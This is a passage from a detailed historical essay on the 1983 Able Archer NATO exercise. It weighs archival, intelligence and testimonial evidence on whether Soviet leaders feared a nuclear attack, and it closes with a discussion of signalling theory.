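Kramer offers more direct evidence about the Kremlin, from the Politburo's meetings. At its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, the Politburo discussed domestic business, such as choosing members of the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature. On 24 November, the day after the first new missiles reached West Germany, it mostly discussed the economy. It also decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace as the Korean airliner had. Miles thinks leaders who had just feared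 a nuclear attack would hardly have made this decision. But Andropov had warned Western visitors about war by accident, and a government afraid of accidental war would have had good reason to restrain its fighter pilots.

Miles gives three reasons to doubt that Andropov, who was in hospital, discussed the exercise at his bedside with a few advisers. Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits. Most of the officials he would have summoned, or their close colleagues, later denied there had been a scare. And when Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner, the Politburo held an emergency meeting without him, chaired by Konstantin Chernenko.

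Together, this evidence makes a secret crisis meeting unlikely. It is weaker evidence about Andropov's own beliefs, because he was ill and could have worried without calling a meeting. Miles argues from Soviet doctrine and officers' recollections that a pre-emptive strike required the Politburo's involvement, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought that on short warning the decision probably lay with Andropov and Ustinov alone. If the board was right, we can infer less about the danger from the Politburo's agenda than Miles supposes.

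The false alarm of 26 September is also evidence against the view that the Soviet command was expecting war. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the warning, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. Miles argues that officers who expected an attack would have challenged him. But Petrov's reasons for doubting the new system might have persuaded a worried officer too. The episode shows that the General Staff did not expect an attack strongly enough to override those doubts.

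Miles and Kramer also have to explain the telegram that Gordievsky said he saw in London on 8 or 9 November. He said it reported an alert at American bases and led him to think that Moscow feared a countdown to war. No copy has appeared in any archive, and KGB officers who served in Washington did not remember receiving one. Kramer suggests that KGB sources passed on rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misread them as the view of headquarters. That would fit the KGB's order to its officers to report alarming news whether or not they believed it. Gordievsky's later account was also milder than many retellings. He told the writer Ben Macintyre that the exercise was a sign of growing paranoia but "not a cause of urgent concern".

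Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's main findings but asks how much they reveal about nuclear danger in general. He compares the tension of 1983 to kindling and the Able Archer exercise to a match. If Soviet observers knew the exercise was an annual event, the match was weak, and their calm does not show how they would have reacted to something unfamiliar. Torigian thinks the Petrov incident may have been the better test.

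### What Soviet officials said afterwards

Soviet officials who spoke after the Cold War mostly support Miles. Anatoly Chernyaev, a senior analyst in the Central Committee's International Department who later advised Mikhail Gorbachev, said, "We can rule out that there was real fear of a nuclear attack." General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the General Staff on nuclear doctrine, remembered a "period of great tension" but insisted there had never been a war scare. He said nobody had believed an American or NATO strike was likely in the near future. Georgy Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, twice said the exercise had never come to his attention. Gorbachev, a Politburo member at the time, said it had not reached the Politburo.

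In 1991 Marshal Akhromeyev called Gordievsky's revelations "self-serving falsifications" and said that the General Staff would not have shared its secrets with a KGB officer bound for a Western embassy. He also said that war "was not considered imminent."

Jones objects to the denials on the ground that officials may not have recognised the name Able Archer, which became famous only in 1988. Akhromeyev did not remember Able Archer, but he did remember Autumn Forge and Reforger, the much larger manoeuvres that preceded it, as the most dangerous NATO exercises. Jones's objection could explain why a diplomat such as Kornienko had no memory of Able Archer. It is less convincing for intelligence officers, because East German analysts had put the name in the title of a report on the 1981 exercise, and the Czechoslovak report on 1983 treated Able Archer as a distinct part of the autumn series.

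Retired officials had reasons both to deny that they had panicked and to claim that they had. A general would be embarrassed to admit that he had nearly mistaken an exercise for a war, and Akhromeyev had reason to discredit a defector, but a real scare would have made Reagan look reckless. The officials also acknowledged other dangers. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who had run the KGB's foreign intelligence, called the shooting down of the Korean airliner the most dangerous episode of the 1980s. Kataev and Surikov, who took part in the same interview project as Danilevich, talked readily about American plans or weapons for striking first. Miles also cites about twenty Russian memoirs and histories that cover the period without mentioning Able Archer, and embarrassment is less likely to explain so many omissions than one general's denial.

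The testimony that Moscow did not expect an attack is weakest on Andropov, the Soviet leader in 1983. Miles uses Dobrynin's memoirs to argue that Soviet policymakers never envisaged an American surprise attack like the one on Pearl Harbor and feared accidental war instead. His summary leaves out that Dobrynin called Andropov a "probable exception."

In an earlier article, Barrass had invoked the old rule of evidence that what people said at the time is preferable to what they said later. Jones quoted the rule back at him and pointed to British documents from the spring of 1984, which described "an unprecedented Soviet reaction" to the exercise. But those documents record the views of British officials rather than the words of Soviet leaders. Rupp's statements show why the rule is useful. In 1983 he told his East German handlers that NATO was not preparing for war, but in 2015 he told an interviewer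 that the Soviets had been "completely convinced" that the exercise was cover for a real strike. Barrass takes the later statement "with a good pinch of salt".

But the rule also counts against Miles, since the Soviet denials date from 1990 or later. The records from 1983 are mixed. Miles reports that Warsaw Pact defence ministers discussed Western superiority that November without raising the possibility that NATO might strike first. Ustinov had raised it with the same group in October, in a speech that Miles does not discuss. On 19 November Ustinov warned in *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish" from a real deployment for aggression, according to the National Security Archive. The missiles reached West Germany four days later, so the warning could have been sincere, part of the campaign, or both.

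### "Checkmate" without a war

Andropov stated the fear of coercion most clearly in a talk with Mielke in July 1981. He thought that the two sides were equal in missiles, tanks and submarines, and that the Americans led slightly in aircraft. He expected the United States to spend $1.5 trillion on new weapons, including the MX, Trident submarines and medium-range missiles in Europe. Noting that this was perhaps only his own opinion, he said that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He said they were "not building the factories and palaces in order to destroy them". In his view, they wanted superiority so that they could "check" the Soviet Union and then declare "checkmate" without a war.

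In chess, a check forces a player to respond, and checkmate ends the game without the king being captured. Other parts of the conversation suggest what Andropov thought the Americans would demand. He complained that they would not talk unless the Soviet Union promised to "behave properly" everywhere, which he took to mean abandoning national liberation movements. Western banks had stopped lending, and Washington was pressing its allies over a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union. He called political and ideological subversion the main method of the struggle and gave the unrest in Poland as an example. If the Soviet Union had accepted such terms, it would have lost much of its influence abroad, and perhaps its hold on Eastern Europe, without a war.

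The National Security Archive calls the remark ominous and takes it to mean that Andropov thought a Western attack was at least possible, while Miles takes it to mean that Andropov thought American leaders understood the risks of war. Miles's reading fits the words better, although Andropov added, "Maybe I am wrong." Andropov had ordered the KGB to look for signs of attack only two months before, but he could have done so while thinking an attack unlikely.

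Andropov's remark to Mielke may partly explain why Dobrynin considered him an exception. Dobrynin recalled that Andropov, while head of the KGB, had believed the Reagan administration was "actively preparing for war", which is almost exactly the first half of what Andropov told Mielke. If Dobrynin remembered that half but forgot the qualification, Andropov was less of an exception than he seems. This is a conjecture, and Andropov may have expressed more alarm to Dobrynin on another occasion.

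Andropov's view may also have changed after 1981. He spoke to Mielke before the Defense Guidance leaked, before Reagan announced the missile shield and more than two years before the Pershing II arrived. By January 1983 he was telling Warsaw Pact leaders that it was hard to distinguish American "blackmail" from readiness for war. He had not abandoned his earlier explanation, that the Americans were trying to coerce Moscow, but he no longer sounded confident in it.

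Akhromeyev's recollection in 1990 does not neatly fit a fear of coercion either. He had thought that the United States was pressing for world supremacy and that this might end in war. That is closer to fear of a future first-strike capability, a fear for which Miles himself supplies much of the evidence. Warsaw Pact analysts worried that accurate MX and Trident D-5 missiles would one day destroy most Soviet weapons and that a missile shield would stop the rest. When Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, discussed the shield with George Shultz in January 1985, he called the threat "clear almost to the point of being primitive".

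In 1981 East German officials found some comfort in the American build-up because they predicted that military spending would take money from social programmes and win votes for socialist parties across the West. They were thinking years ahead, and people who expected a nuclear attack within months would have had little interest in Western elections.

The 1984 estimate also took this longer-term worry seriously, though it dismissed the fear of imminent war. It judged that the Kremlin really believed the United States was trying to restore a military position that would severely undercut Soviet power in the world. It cautioned that this belief could make Soviet leaders more willing to take risks to recover the initiative, and that the warning signs might be ambiguous.

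The kind of fear also determined what could have reassured Moscow. The White House kept Reagan, Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of Able Archer 83 to signal that it was only a rehearsal. That might have comforted a Soviet leader who feared an imminent attack, but one who feared "checkmate" would have wanted to know what the Americans meant to do with their new weapons after the exercise.

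## What Soviet forces did during Able Archer 83

Soviet speeches from 1983 and memories of that year support both sides of the dispute, so the actions of Soviet forces are important evidence. Historians on both sides accept that some Soviet air units went on alert around the time of Able Archer 83. They disagree about how far the alert spread and whether commanders ordered it because they thought a real attack might be coming.

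### The exercise

Able Archer 83 was a command post exercise in which NATO headquarters across Europe exchanged messages about an imaginary war. Jones published a summary of the script from SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe. In it, new leaders come to power in "Orange", which stood for the Warsaw Pact, and resent Western gains in the Persian Gulf. Orange invades Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then attacks NATO on every front and uses chemical weapons. "Blue", the NATO side, was already retreating when play began. Air Chief Marshal Sir Peter Terry, who played NATO's supreme commander, asked for permission to use nuclear weapons against fixed targets in Orange's satellite countries, and stand-ins for the political leaders agreed. Orange kept advancing, so he asked for a second round of strikes. The exercise ended on the morning of that simulated second round.

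For the 1983 version of this annual exercise, NATO substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, according to a British report of March 1984 quoted by State Department historians in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. In earlier years the imaginary forces had been at General Alert from the start. In 1983, messages sent beforehand moved them on paper from normal readiness through the alert stages. An eavesdropper would therefore have heard what sounded like NATO preparing for war, rather than a war already under way.

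Other details could have worried an eavesdropper. Staff moved to an alternate war headquarters and wore helmets, gas masks and chemical suits. American airmen repeatedly called B-52 flights "strikes", a word that implied nuclear weapons, though they usually corrected themselves. According to Jones and colleagues, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also found that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. That is odd for a headquarters-only exercise, but the aircraft may have belonged to separate readiness tests that American air bases were holding at the same time.

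Large manoeuvres with real troops came before Able Archer. That autumn the US Air Force flew 19,000 soldiers and 1,500 tons of cargo to Europe in about 170 flights, many of them in radio silence. Most of the soldiers came for Reforger, an annual rehearsal for reinforcing West Germany. The airlift was hardly secret, since this was the fifteenth Reforger and 27 observers attended under the 1975 Helsinki agreement on security in Europe. Still, Soviet planners could not dismiss all of that autumn's activity as exercises on paper.

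NATO's supreme commander also decided beforehand to reduce the scale of the simulated nuclear exchange, and according to SHAPE's summary, the exercise included less nuclear play than in earlier years. The evidence for the better-known precaution, keeping Reagan, Bush and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise, is largely Robert McFarlane's memory. Caspar Weinberger did not remember it, and SHAPE's historian, Gregory Pedlow, wrote that nobody had ever planned for national leaders to take part.

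Sources disagree about when the exercise began. SHAPE and the US Air Force's report written soon afterwards both give 7 November, which is almost certainly right. The British report and Gordievsky give 2 November. Barrass also used that date, and Jones corrected him in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017). Some writers give 4 November, when Orange attacks NATO in the script. People who followed NATO's communications may have dated the exercise earlier than the people who ran it because of the preliminary messages about alert stages.

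### The air alert in East Germany and Poland

American intelligence noticed the alert while it was still under way. *USSR-East Germany Air Units Alerted* (1983), a top-secret article in the National Intelligence Daily of 10 November, reported that the Soviet Union had raised the readiness of its air units, including strike forces in East Germany, in response to Able Archer. Soviet fighters there had gone on alert during earlier NATO exercises and Soviet holidays, but this alert was unusually broad and included strike units. The analysts interpreted it as training because it seemed to involve mainly air units.

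Much of the detail comes from *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989), the letter that prompted the board's review. It describes two National Security Agency reports. According to the first, of 4 November, the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on heightened alert since the evening of 2 November. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If every regiment obeyed, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. One squadron, at Neuruppin, asked to leave off its electronic jamming pods because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading a wartime combination of weapons it had never carried before.

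According to the second report, of 2 December, Marshal Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet Air Forces, had ordered all units of the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland on alert, "which included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". This is the most alarming phrase in the published evidence, but it is third-hand, because Perroots was quoting the agency's account of intelligence that nobody outside government has seen. "Preparations" could also mean anything from checking procedures to loading bombs onto aircraft.

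Miles objects that none of this proves Soviet crews loaded live nuclear weapons. He is right about Neuruppin, where the new load could have been conventional. But he does not discuss the sentence about the 4th Air Army. The sceptical 1984 estimate also lists the "readying of nuclear strike forces" among the Soviet reactions, so the dispute is mostly about why Soviet commanders readied them.

Two details count against an innocent explanation. First, Soviet commanders had orders to carry out the measures quietly "under the guise of routine training", so they probably did not regard them as routine training, unless concealment was itself part of the exercise. The secrecy also makes it unlikely that the alert was part of the campaign to frighten Western voters, who could not be frightened by something they did not know about. Second, according to the 1984 estimate, as Jones quotes it, the units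 went on alert "in what was declared to be a threat of possible aggression". That declaration may have been sincere, or it may have been the standard wording of a Soviet drill, much as NATO's own script began with an Orange attack.

### Extra flights, grounded aircraft and moving warheads

The board published the longest list of Soviet reactions, and State Department historians reprinted its main passages. According to the board, the Soviet Union flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. Some crossed the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents Seas, and the board thought these were probably meant to check whether the US Navy was moving forward. The 1984 estimate also mentions extra flights. These missions are weak evidence of fear, because NATO was using new procedures that any intelligence service would have wanted to record. But if the board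 was right about the purpose of the sea flights, someone in Moscow was checking for forward naval movement, a sign of real war that a headquarters exercise would not produce.

The board also found that Soviet air units had stopped all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible available for combat. A long holiday weekend could also explain the halt. The 4th was a Friday, and Monday the 7th and Tuesday the 8th were public holidays for the anniversary of the Revolution, so the halt covered only three ordinary working days. Perroots, who thought the flying had stopped a day earlier, acknowledged that the holiday could explain it, but he still wrote that Soviet commanders had secretly ordered the halt. American intelligence did not become suspicious for almost a week, until overhead photographs showed fully armed fighters on alert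 at an East German base.

The claim that Soviet helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them would, if true, be much more serious. It appears in the board's list, but censors removed the lines that introduce the list. Until those lines are released, readers cannot judge the claim's reliability or tell whether American intelligence saw the helicopters, intercepted an order to send them, or inferred that they had flown. The board used the word "probably" just before the censored passage, and Perroots does not mention helicopters in his letter. An air force practising for nuclear war might also move real or dummy warheads.

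### General Yesin and the missile forces

Viktor Yesin, later a colonel general, worked on SS-20 missiles at the headquarters of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces in 1983. In an interview with the historian Taylor Downing, which the National Security Archive published in 2018, he recalled that his own and other nuclear forces went on "combat alert" during the exercise and that headquarters received news of it every six or eight hours. He was fairly sure that Marshal Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, was in the protected central command post at the exercise's climax. But he said the missile crews "didn't have to get close to the launch", and he thought the tension was lower than in the Cuban missile crisis, when he had served in Cuba.

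Yesin is the only witness in this group who describes his own service, but he was speaking decades later and no published document confirms the alert. His account also conflicts with the CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots*, in which two senior officials wrote that no Soviet strategic forces other than the air units had adopted such a posture. Either Yesin's memory was wrong or American intelligence failed to detect that nuclear missiles were on alert.

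He said the Soviet side knew that NATO was "not really preparing for a nuclear blow", although "we couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of one. Miles quotes a similar remark by Yesin without the qualification. With the qualification, the remark describes a precaution against something unlikely.

### The KGB's telegrams

Gordievsky published a telegram that KGB headquarters sent to London on 5 November. According to the telegram, only seven to ten days might pass between a preliminary decision to attack and the order to strike. Officers were to watch for consultations between American and British leaders, alerts at military bases and new channels of communication. Able Archer produced at least some of these signs. But headquarters was answering a request from the London station, so the timing may be a coincidence. Gordievsky also published the telegram only in English, without the Russian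 facsimile he supplied for other documents.

According to Gordievsky himself, the flash telegrams of 8 or 9 November implied that a countdown to war was only one of several possible explanations for the alert at American bases. A suicide bomber had killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut on 23 October, so the bases had an ordinary reason to tighten security.

The board also mentions the telegrams and adds that the GRU sent its officers similar messages. This supports Gordievsky's account independently only if the board had another source, but censors removed the footnote. If the board relied on him, a historian who cites both is counting one witness twice. The same mistake could have led KGB analysts to treat one NATO exercise as several warnings.

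The air alert adds something to Gordievsky's evidence because he knew nothing about it, and American intelligence learned of the alert and the telegrams through different channels. However, his own opinion was less alarming than the telegrams. According to Perroots, Gordievsky told his debriefers in 1985 that he had never believed in the threat, and that the hysteria over RYAN might have been an internal political ploy.

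### Whether the dates fit

A sceptic can object that the air alert began five days before the exercise. The table sets the script beside the reported Soviet actions.

| November 1983 | NATO's exercise | Reported Soviet action |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 1 | | Warsaw Pact listening units turn to the exercise |
| Wednesday 2 | | Air alert begins in East Germany after dark |
| Friday 4 | Orange attacks NATO (script only) | Flights stop, by the board's dates |
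| Saturday 5 | | KGB telegram to London |
| Sunday 6 | Orange uses chemical weapons (script only) | |
| Monday 7 | Exercise begins; commander asks for guidance on nuclear use | Holiday |
| Tuesday 8 | Commander asks to use nuclear weapons; request approved that evening | Flash telegrams, on this day or the next |
| Wednesday 9 | First nuclear use | |
| Thursday 10 | Approval for more | Last day without flights |
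| Friday 11 | Second nuclear use; exercise ends | Flight training resumes; alert ends |

Soviet aircraft were armed and waiting before Terry had asked permission to use nuclear weapons, which rules out the popular story that NATO's realistic rehearsal frightened Soviet forces into going on alert. The alert may still have been connected to Able Archer. The board thought that Soviet planners expected the exercise to fall between 3 and 11 November, and the alert ran from the evening of the 2nd to the 11th. American analysts already knew on the 10th that it was due to last one more day.

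Soviet commanders seem to have planned the alert around the exercise, with a fixed end. They would have done the same for a training drill or to guard against an attack disguised as an exercise, which the KGB had warned about in February. Perroots reported that, according to Gordievsky, KGB officers in Moscow had decided by March that Able Archer 83 would be excellent cover for an attack. This is hard to reconcile with Kryuchkov's visit to East Berlin in October, when he gave no hint that an attack was near.

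On the day the alert ended, Ustinov told senior officers in Moscow that "no enemy intrigues will catch us unawares" and called for greater combat readiness. The board thought this a plausible explanation of the alert. In February 1984, an article in a confidential General Staff journal reviewed the exercises, including Able Archer, and commented that it had been difficult to distinguish NATO's training from preparation for large-scale aggression. The writer attributed this opinion to "Western military observers", but the National Security Archive suspects that he did so to disguise criticism of the Soviet military. Neither Ustinov nor the writer claimed that the Soviet Union had expected an attack that week.

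### What a partial alert can show

The 1984 estimate found the air alert reassuring. "By confining heightened readiness to selected air units," it argued, Moscow had "clearly revealed" that it did not think a NATO attack was possible at the time. Miles quotes the argument with approval. If Soviet leaders had believed that missiles might land within days, they would surely also have sent submarines to sea and prepared the army.

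The estimate's argument depends on American intelligence having seen everything. The board pointed out that American intelligence did not learn the extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise. It also criticized the analysts for never saying what precautions they would have expected a worried Soviet Union to take. In a joint assessment completed three days after the exercise, the Pentagon and the CIA had admitted, "We do not know what would convince them that a US strike was imminent."

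Perroots said the claim that Americans would have detected a real alert was perhaps "whistling through the graveyard". Yesin's account, if accurate, would show that his doubt was justified.

Even if only air units took part, the argument is weaker than its proponents thought. A partial alert is strong evidence that the Soviets did not think an attack was likely, but poor evidence that they ruled one out. Weinberger recalled becoming alarmed at an annual North Korean manoeuvre, although everybody knew what it was, because he kept asking, "What if it isn't?" A defence ministry with the same worry would take a few limited precautions even if it thought an attack unlikely.

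Suppose an analyst considers three possible states of mind in the Soviet command and then learns of a partial, concealed alert. The numbers in this example are invented.

| State of mind | Analyst's belief beforehand | Chance of such an alert | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconcerned, only training | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Wary of a small risk | 35% | 40% | 69% |
| Expecting an attack | 5% | 5% | 1% |

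The analyst can almost rule out that Soviet commanders expected an attack, but should now think it more likely that they were wary. This result depends on the second row of numbers. If an unconcerned command would also have held such an alert 40 per cent of the time, the evidence would not distinguish training from wariness, and the analyst would still think training more likely. So it matters most how often Soviet air units had done the same thing before. The board wrote that it had previously seen such activity only in crises. American analysts in November 1983 thought the alert was unusual but could still see it as training.

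A command can be wary without being on the verge of firing. If it puts the chance of an attack at a few per cent, that is far below any of Ellsberg's thresholds for striking first. The danger was that something might have raised that estimate.

### What Perroots decided

Perroots saw the first National Security Agency report on the morning of 5 November at Ramstein, the American air base in West Germany. He told General Billy Minter, who commanded US Air Forces in Europe, that something unusual was happening in East Germany, probably in reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the real readiness of American aircraft. Perroots advised him to watch and wait, because there was too little evidence to justify raising it. Several days later the Soviet air units returned to normal.

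Perroots did not know about RYAN or the nuclear preparations in Poland, which the agency reported in December. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known. He added that, according to Gordievsky, analysts in Moscow had predicted that the West would attack from State Orange, one of NATO's alert stages. By Perroots's account, NATO's forces were simulating State Orange when Minter asked for his advice. A real American alert would have given Soviet listeners a second sign, separate from the exercise script, that the attack had begun. Schelling warned of this kind of danger, in which two sides' precautions frighten each other. Perroots averted it by not recommending an alert, and the board called his advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

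Perroots's letter is strong evidence about the American side of the episode but weaker evidence about the Soviet side. Although he had been in the room with Minter, he knew about Soviet intentions only from intercepts and Gordievsky. He also wrote more than five years later and gave the wrong starting date for the exercise. Miles notes that Perroots had seen nothing unusual in Soviet interest at the time, and that Gordievsky's reports, rather than new information about the aircraft, changed his mind. This account overlooks the December report on the 4th Air Army, which Perroots said made the picture "much more ominous". He had started lobbying colleagues about Able Archer long before Gordievsky's reports reached him in 1985. He also suggested moving the exercise away from the Soviet holiday, because the holiday made it impossible to know why aircraft were not flying.

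In their reply, the CIA officials called the alert "a worrisome episode" but found nothing in the letter that changed the agency's strategic judgements. They accepted that Washington had held relevant information that Perroots lacked, and took seriously his fear that another officer in his place might recommend an American alert, with "serious escalatory consequences". They considered several possible motives for the Soviet alert, including fear of a surprise attack and a deal in which Andropov promised the generals more resources in return for their support. They also noted that, while Perroots was running the Defense Intelligence Agency, its analysts had agreed with a 1988 assessment that at least some Soviet leaders had thought a surprise NATO attack possible even without a crisis. This weakens his complaint, because American intelligence had already moved some way towards his view.

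The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed on 26 September came six weeks earlier and was unconnected with any NATO exercise. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors that the alarm was false or did not report it at all. His superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log. No published evidence links the incident to the November air alert, but the incident shows that the Soviet warning system could, on its own, report an attack that was not happening. If the same fault had occurred between 2 and 11 November, with armed aircraft on 30 minutes' notice and Able Archer under way, the officer on duty would have had a harder decision.

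### The pages the State Department removed

The State Department published a transcription of Perroots's letter in February 2021, in an appendix to *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The whole volume disappeared from the department's website in 2022. When it returned in January 2025, 15 pages were missing, including the letter, the CIA's reply and a memorandum of McFarlane's recollections. Jones's *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History* made the removal public in November 2025. Jones and a colleague compared the department's other online volumes with archived copies and found no similar deletions.

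Jones had sued the CIA for a copy of the original letter. A federal judge ruled that the agency did not have to release it because it had not been properly involved in publishing the transcription, and an appeals court agreed in 2024. The State Department told Jones that it had removed the pages because both courts had upheld the withholding. However, according to the National Security Archive (2025), the appeals court said nothing about removing pages already in print. The ruling also cannot explain why the volume had disappeared two years earlier.

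The Archive has posted copies of all 15 removed pages, so the evidence is still available. But the official record no longer includes the letter or the State Department historians' judgment that the Soviet military "unquestionably reacted to Able Archer differently than to previous NATO exercises", for reasons that remained unclear. The Defense Intelligence Agency could not locate the original letter, according to Unredacted's *General Leonard H. Perroots, Who Deescalated Risk of Nuclear War* (2017). The CIA has said it could not locate a 1985 report based on Gordievsky's debriefing. The official volume still contains a shorter note on the exercise, with the board's censored list of Soviet actions.

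### Documents that would settle the question

Historians know about the alert mostly from American intelligence, and about Soviet thinking mostly from interviews. The following records could connect the alert to that thinking.

| Document | Probable holder | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Marshal Kutakhov's alert order | Russian military archives | The reason he gave, and whether he set the end date in advance |
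| Duty logs of the Strategic Rocket Forces, November 1983 | Russian military archives | Whether the missile alert that Yesin remembered took place |
| The flash telegrams of 8 or 9 November | Russian intelligence archives | Whether headquarters mentioned a countdown to war |
| The National Security Agency's two reports | US government | What the agency knew about nuclear weapons in Poland |
| The board's uncensored list of Soviet actions | US government | Whether anyone saw the helicopters |
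| *The Detection of Soviet Preparations for War Against NATO* | British government, which has released the first page | What Britain knew |

The order from Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet Air Forces, would be the most useful record, especially if historians could compare it with the orders that Soviet air units received during Able Archer in 1981 and 1982. If he issued much the same instructions in those years, the 1983 alert was routine. If the order was new and named a possible surprise attack, he took that possibility seriously enough to arm his aircraft. Even then, historians would need a record from Ustinov's or Andropov's office to know whether the men who could order a nuclear launch shared his concern.

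## Whether words or weapons produced the fear

Whatever Kutakhov's order said, some people in Moscow had come to think an American attack was possible. American officials had talked of prevailing in a nuclear war, and the United States was also buying weapons suited to fighting one.

If the talk alone frightened Soviet leaders, their fear should have risen when the Pentagon's plan leaked in May 1982 and eased when Reagan softened his language in January 1984. If the weapons alone caused the fear, it should have been modest in 1981 and grown as Pershing IIs arrived from November 1983, regardless of what anyone said. The talk may also have changed how Soviet leaders read the weapons, in which case the same missile should have seemed more threatening under Reagan than under Carter.

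### Cheap talk, costly signals and misperception

Scholars of international signalling discount statements that a bluffer could make as easily as anyone else. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for a leader to be more convincing. A leader can sink costs, by paying for something now, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their own hands, by creating a penalty for backing down later, usually imposed by voters. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues that military moves do both. NATO's missile plan fits his description, because governments spent money on it and faced mass protests, and after announcing it in 1979 they could not drop it without humiliation.

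By this standard, Moscow could learn far more from the missiles than from Weinberger's talk. But the costs showed only that NATO badly wanted the missiles. A government that hoped to deter war by denying the enemy a victory would have accepted the same costs as one that planned to attack.

However, *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) showed that even statements that commit a state to nothing can change a rival's view of its intentions. A state that sounds hostile may drive its rival to build arms, find new allies or strike first, so it has a reason to avoid sounding hostile unless it means it. The Reagan administration's language did hurt it by helping the European campaign against the missiles. A Soviet analyst could have reasoned that the administration would not accept this harm unless it meant what it said. But a state planning a surprise attack has the most to lose by alarming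 its victim. Talk of prevailing was therefore better evidence that Washington expected a long contest than that it planned a sudden strike.

Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) separates signals, which a state sends on purpose, from indices, which observers trust because they think the state cannot easily fake them. A speech is a signal, while the leaked Defense Guidance looked more like an index. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis added that people fit new evidence to what they already believe and tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralized and planned than it is. An observer with these tendencies could see a Pentagon official's remark about shovels and a budget request for a new missile as parts of a single plan.

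*Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), by Charles Glaser, argues that weapons can also reveal a state's motives, but only when the state had a choice. If it could have made itself safe with forces that were useless for attack but bought offensive forces anyway, a rival has reason to worry. If it needed those forces for its own safety, the purchase reveals little about its motives. American officials thought they needed accurate missiles to deter the Soviet Union. Theodore Draper thought submarines were enough, and a Soviet analyst who agreed with him would have seen the same missiles as evidence of hostile motives.

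Keren Yarhi-Milo argues in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) that leaders judge an adversary by their own expectations and vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies judge it by the military capabilities they are organized to count. This fits Moscow fairly well. The KGB's computer model scored the balance of power, while Andropov complained to Mielke in July 1981 about Reagan's "vulgar speeches", as Miles reports.

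An example with invented numbers shows how words and weapons can combine as evidence of intent. A Soviet analyst thinks it 60 per cent likely that the United States wants only to be able to punish an attack, 30 per cent likely that it wants to deny the Soviet Union a victory, and 10 per cent likely that it would strike first once it could. A state that wants only to punish has a 10 per cent chance of building very accurate missiles and a 5 per cent chance of talking about prevailing. A state with either of the other two aims has a 90 per cent chance of building the missiles and a 50 per cent chance of talking about prevailing. A second analyst has never heard of deterrence by denial, the second of these aims, so he puts 90 per cent on punishment and 10 per cent on attack.

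| What the analyst has seen | Chance of a would-be attacker, if he allows for denial | The same, if he does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| Talk of prevailing | 22% | 53% |
| Accurate missiles | 21% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 91% |

For an analyst who considers deterrence by denial, words add almost nothing once he has seen the missiles, because states pursuing that strategy talk and build just as attackers do. An analyst who leaves out this innocent explanation becomes nearly certain of first-strike intent when he considers the words and missiles together.

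Soviet officers may have resembled the second analyst. John Hines, who later interviewed many of them for the Pentagon, found in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995) that they held a "very simple concept of deterrence". They threatened massive retaliation for any nuclear use and doubted that a limited nuclear war would stay limited for long. American plans to fight such a war in careful stages were meant to deter, but they would have made little sense to these officers as deterrence.

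### What had happened before RYAN began

Several of the usual suspects came too late to have caused the search for signs of attack.

| Suspected cause | Date | Before Andropov's first order, March 1981? | Before the instruction to London, February 1983? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's decision on new missiles | December 1979 | Yes | Yes |
| Carter's Directive 59 | July 1980 | Yes | Yes |
| American probes at the border | From February 1981 | Yes | Yes |
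| The leak of the Defense Guidance | May 1982 | No | Yes |
| The missile-shield speech | March 1983 | No | No |
| Arrival of the first Pershing IIs | November 1983 | No | No |

One account even treats Reagan's shield speech as a cause of an order that preceded it. The Wilson Center writes that Andropov responded to the missile plans and the speech by telling KGB stations that RYAN had "acquired an especial degree of urgency". According to CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky*, the stations received that message soon after Andropov became party leader in November 1982, and the London telegram that followed dates from February 1983. Reagan did not announce the shield until 23 March.

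These dates rule out some famous words, but not all words, since the Republican platform of 1980 had promised eventual military superiority and Reagan had campaigned on it. They do not rule out weapons either. The Pershing II was still years away in 1981, but Soviet leaders knew from a NATO communiqué, budgets and debate in Western parliaments that it was coming, so their fear of it rested partly on what Western governments said. Unlike a campaign speech, however, the missile had NATO governments' money and prestige behind it. The shield was much closer to pure talk, a speech followed by a research programme, and it alarmed Moscow because of what it might make possible later.

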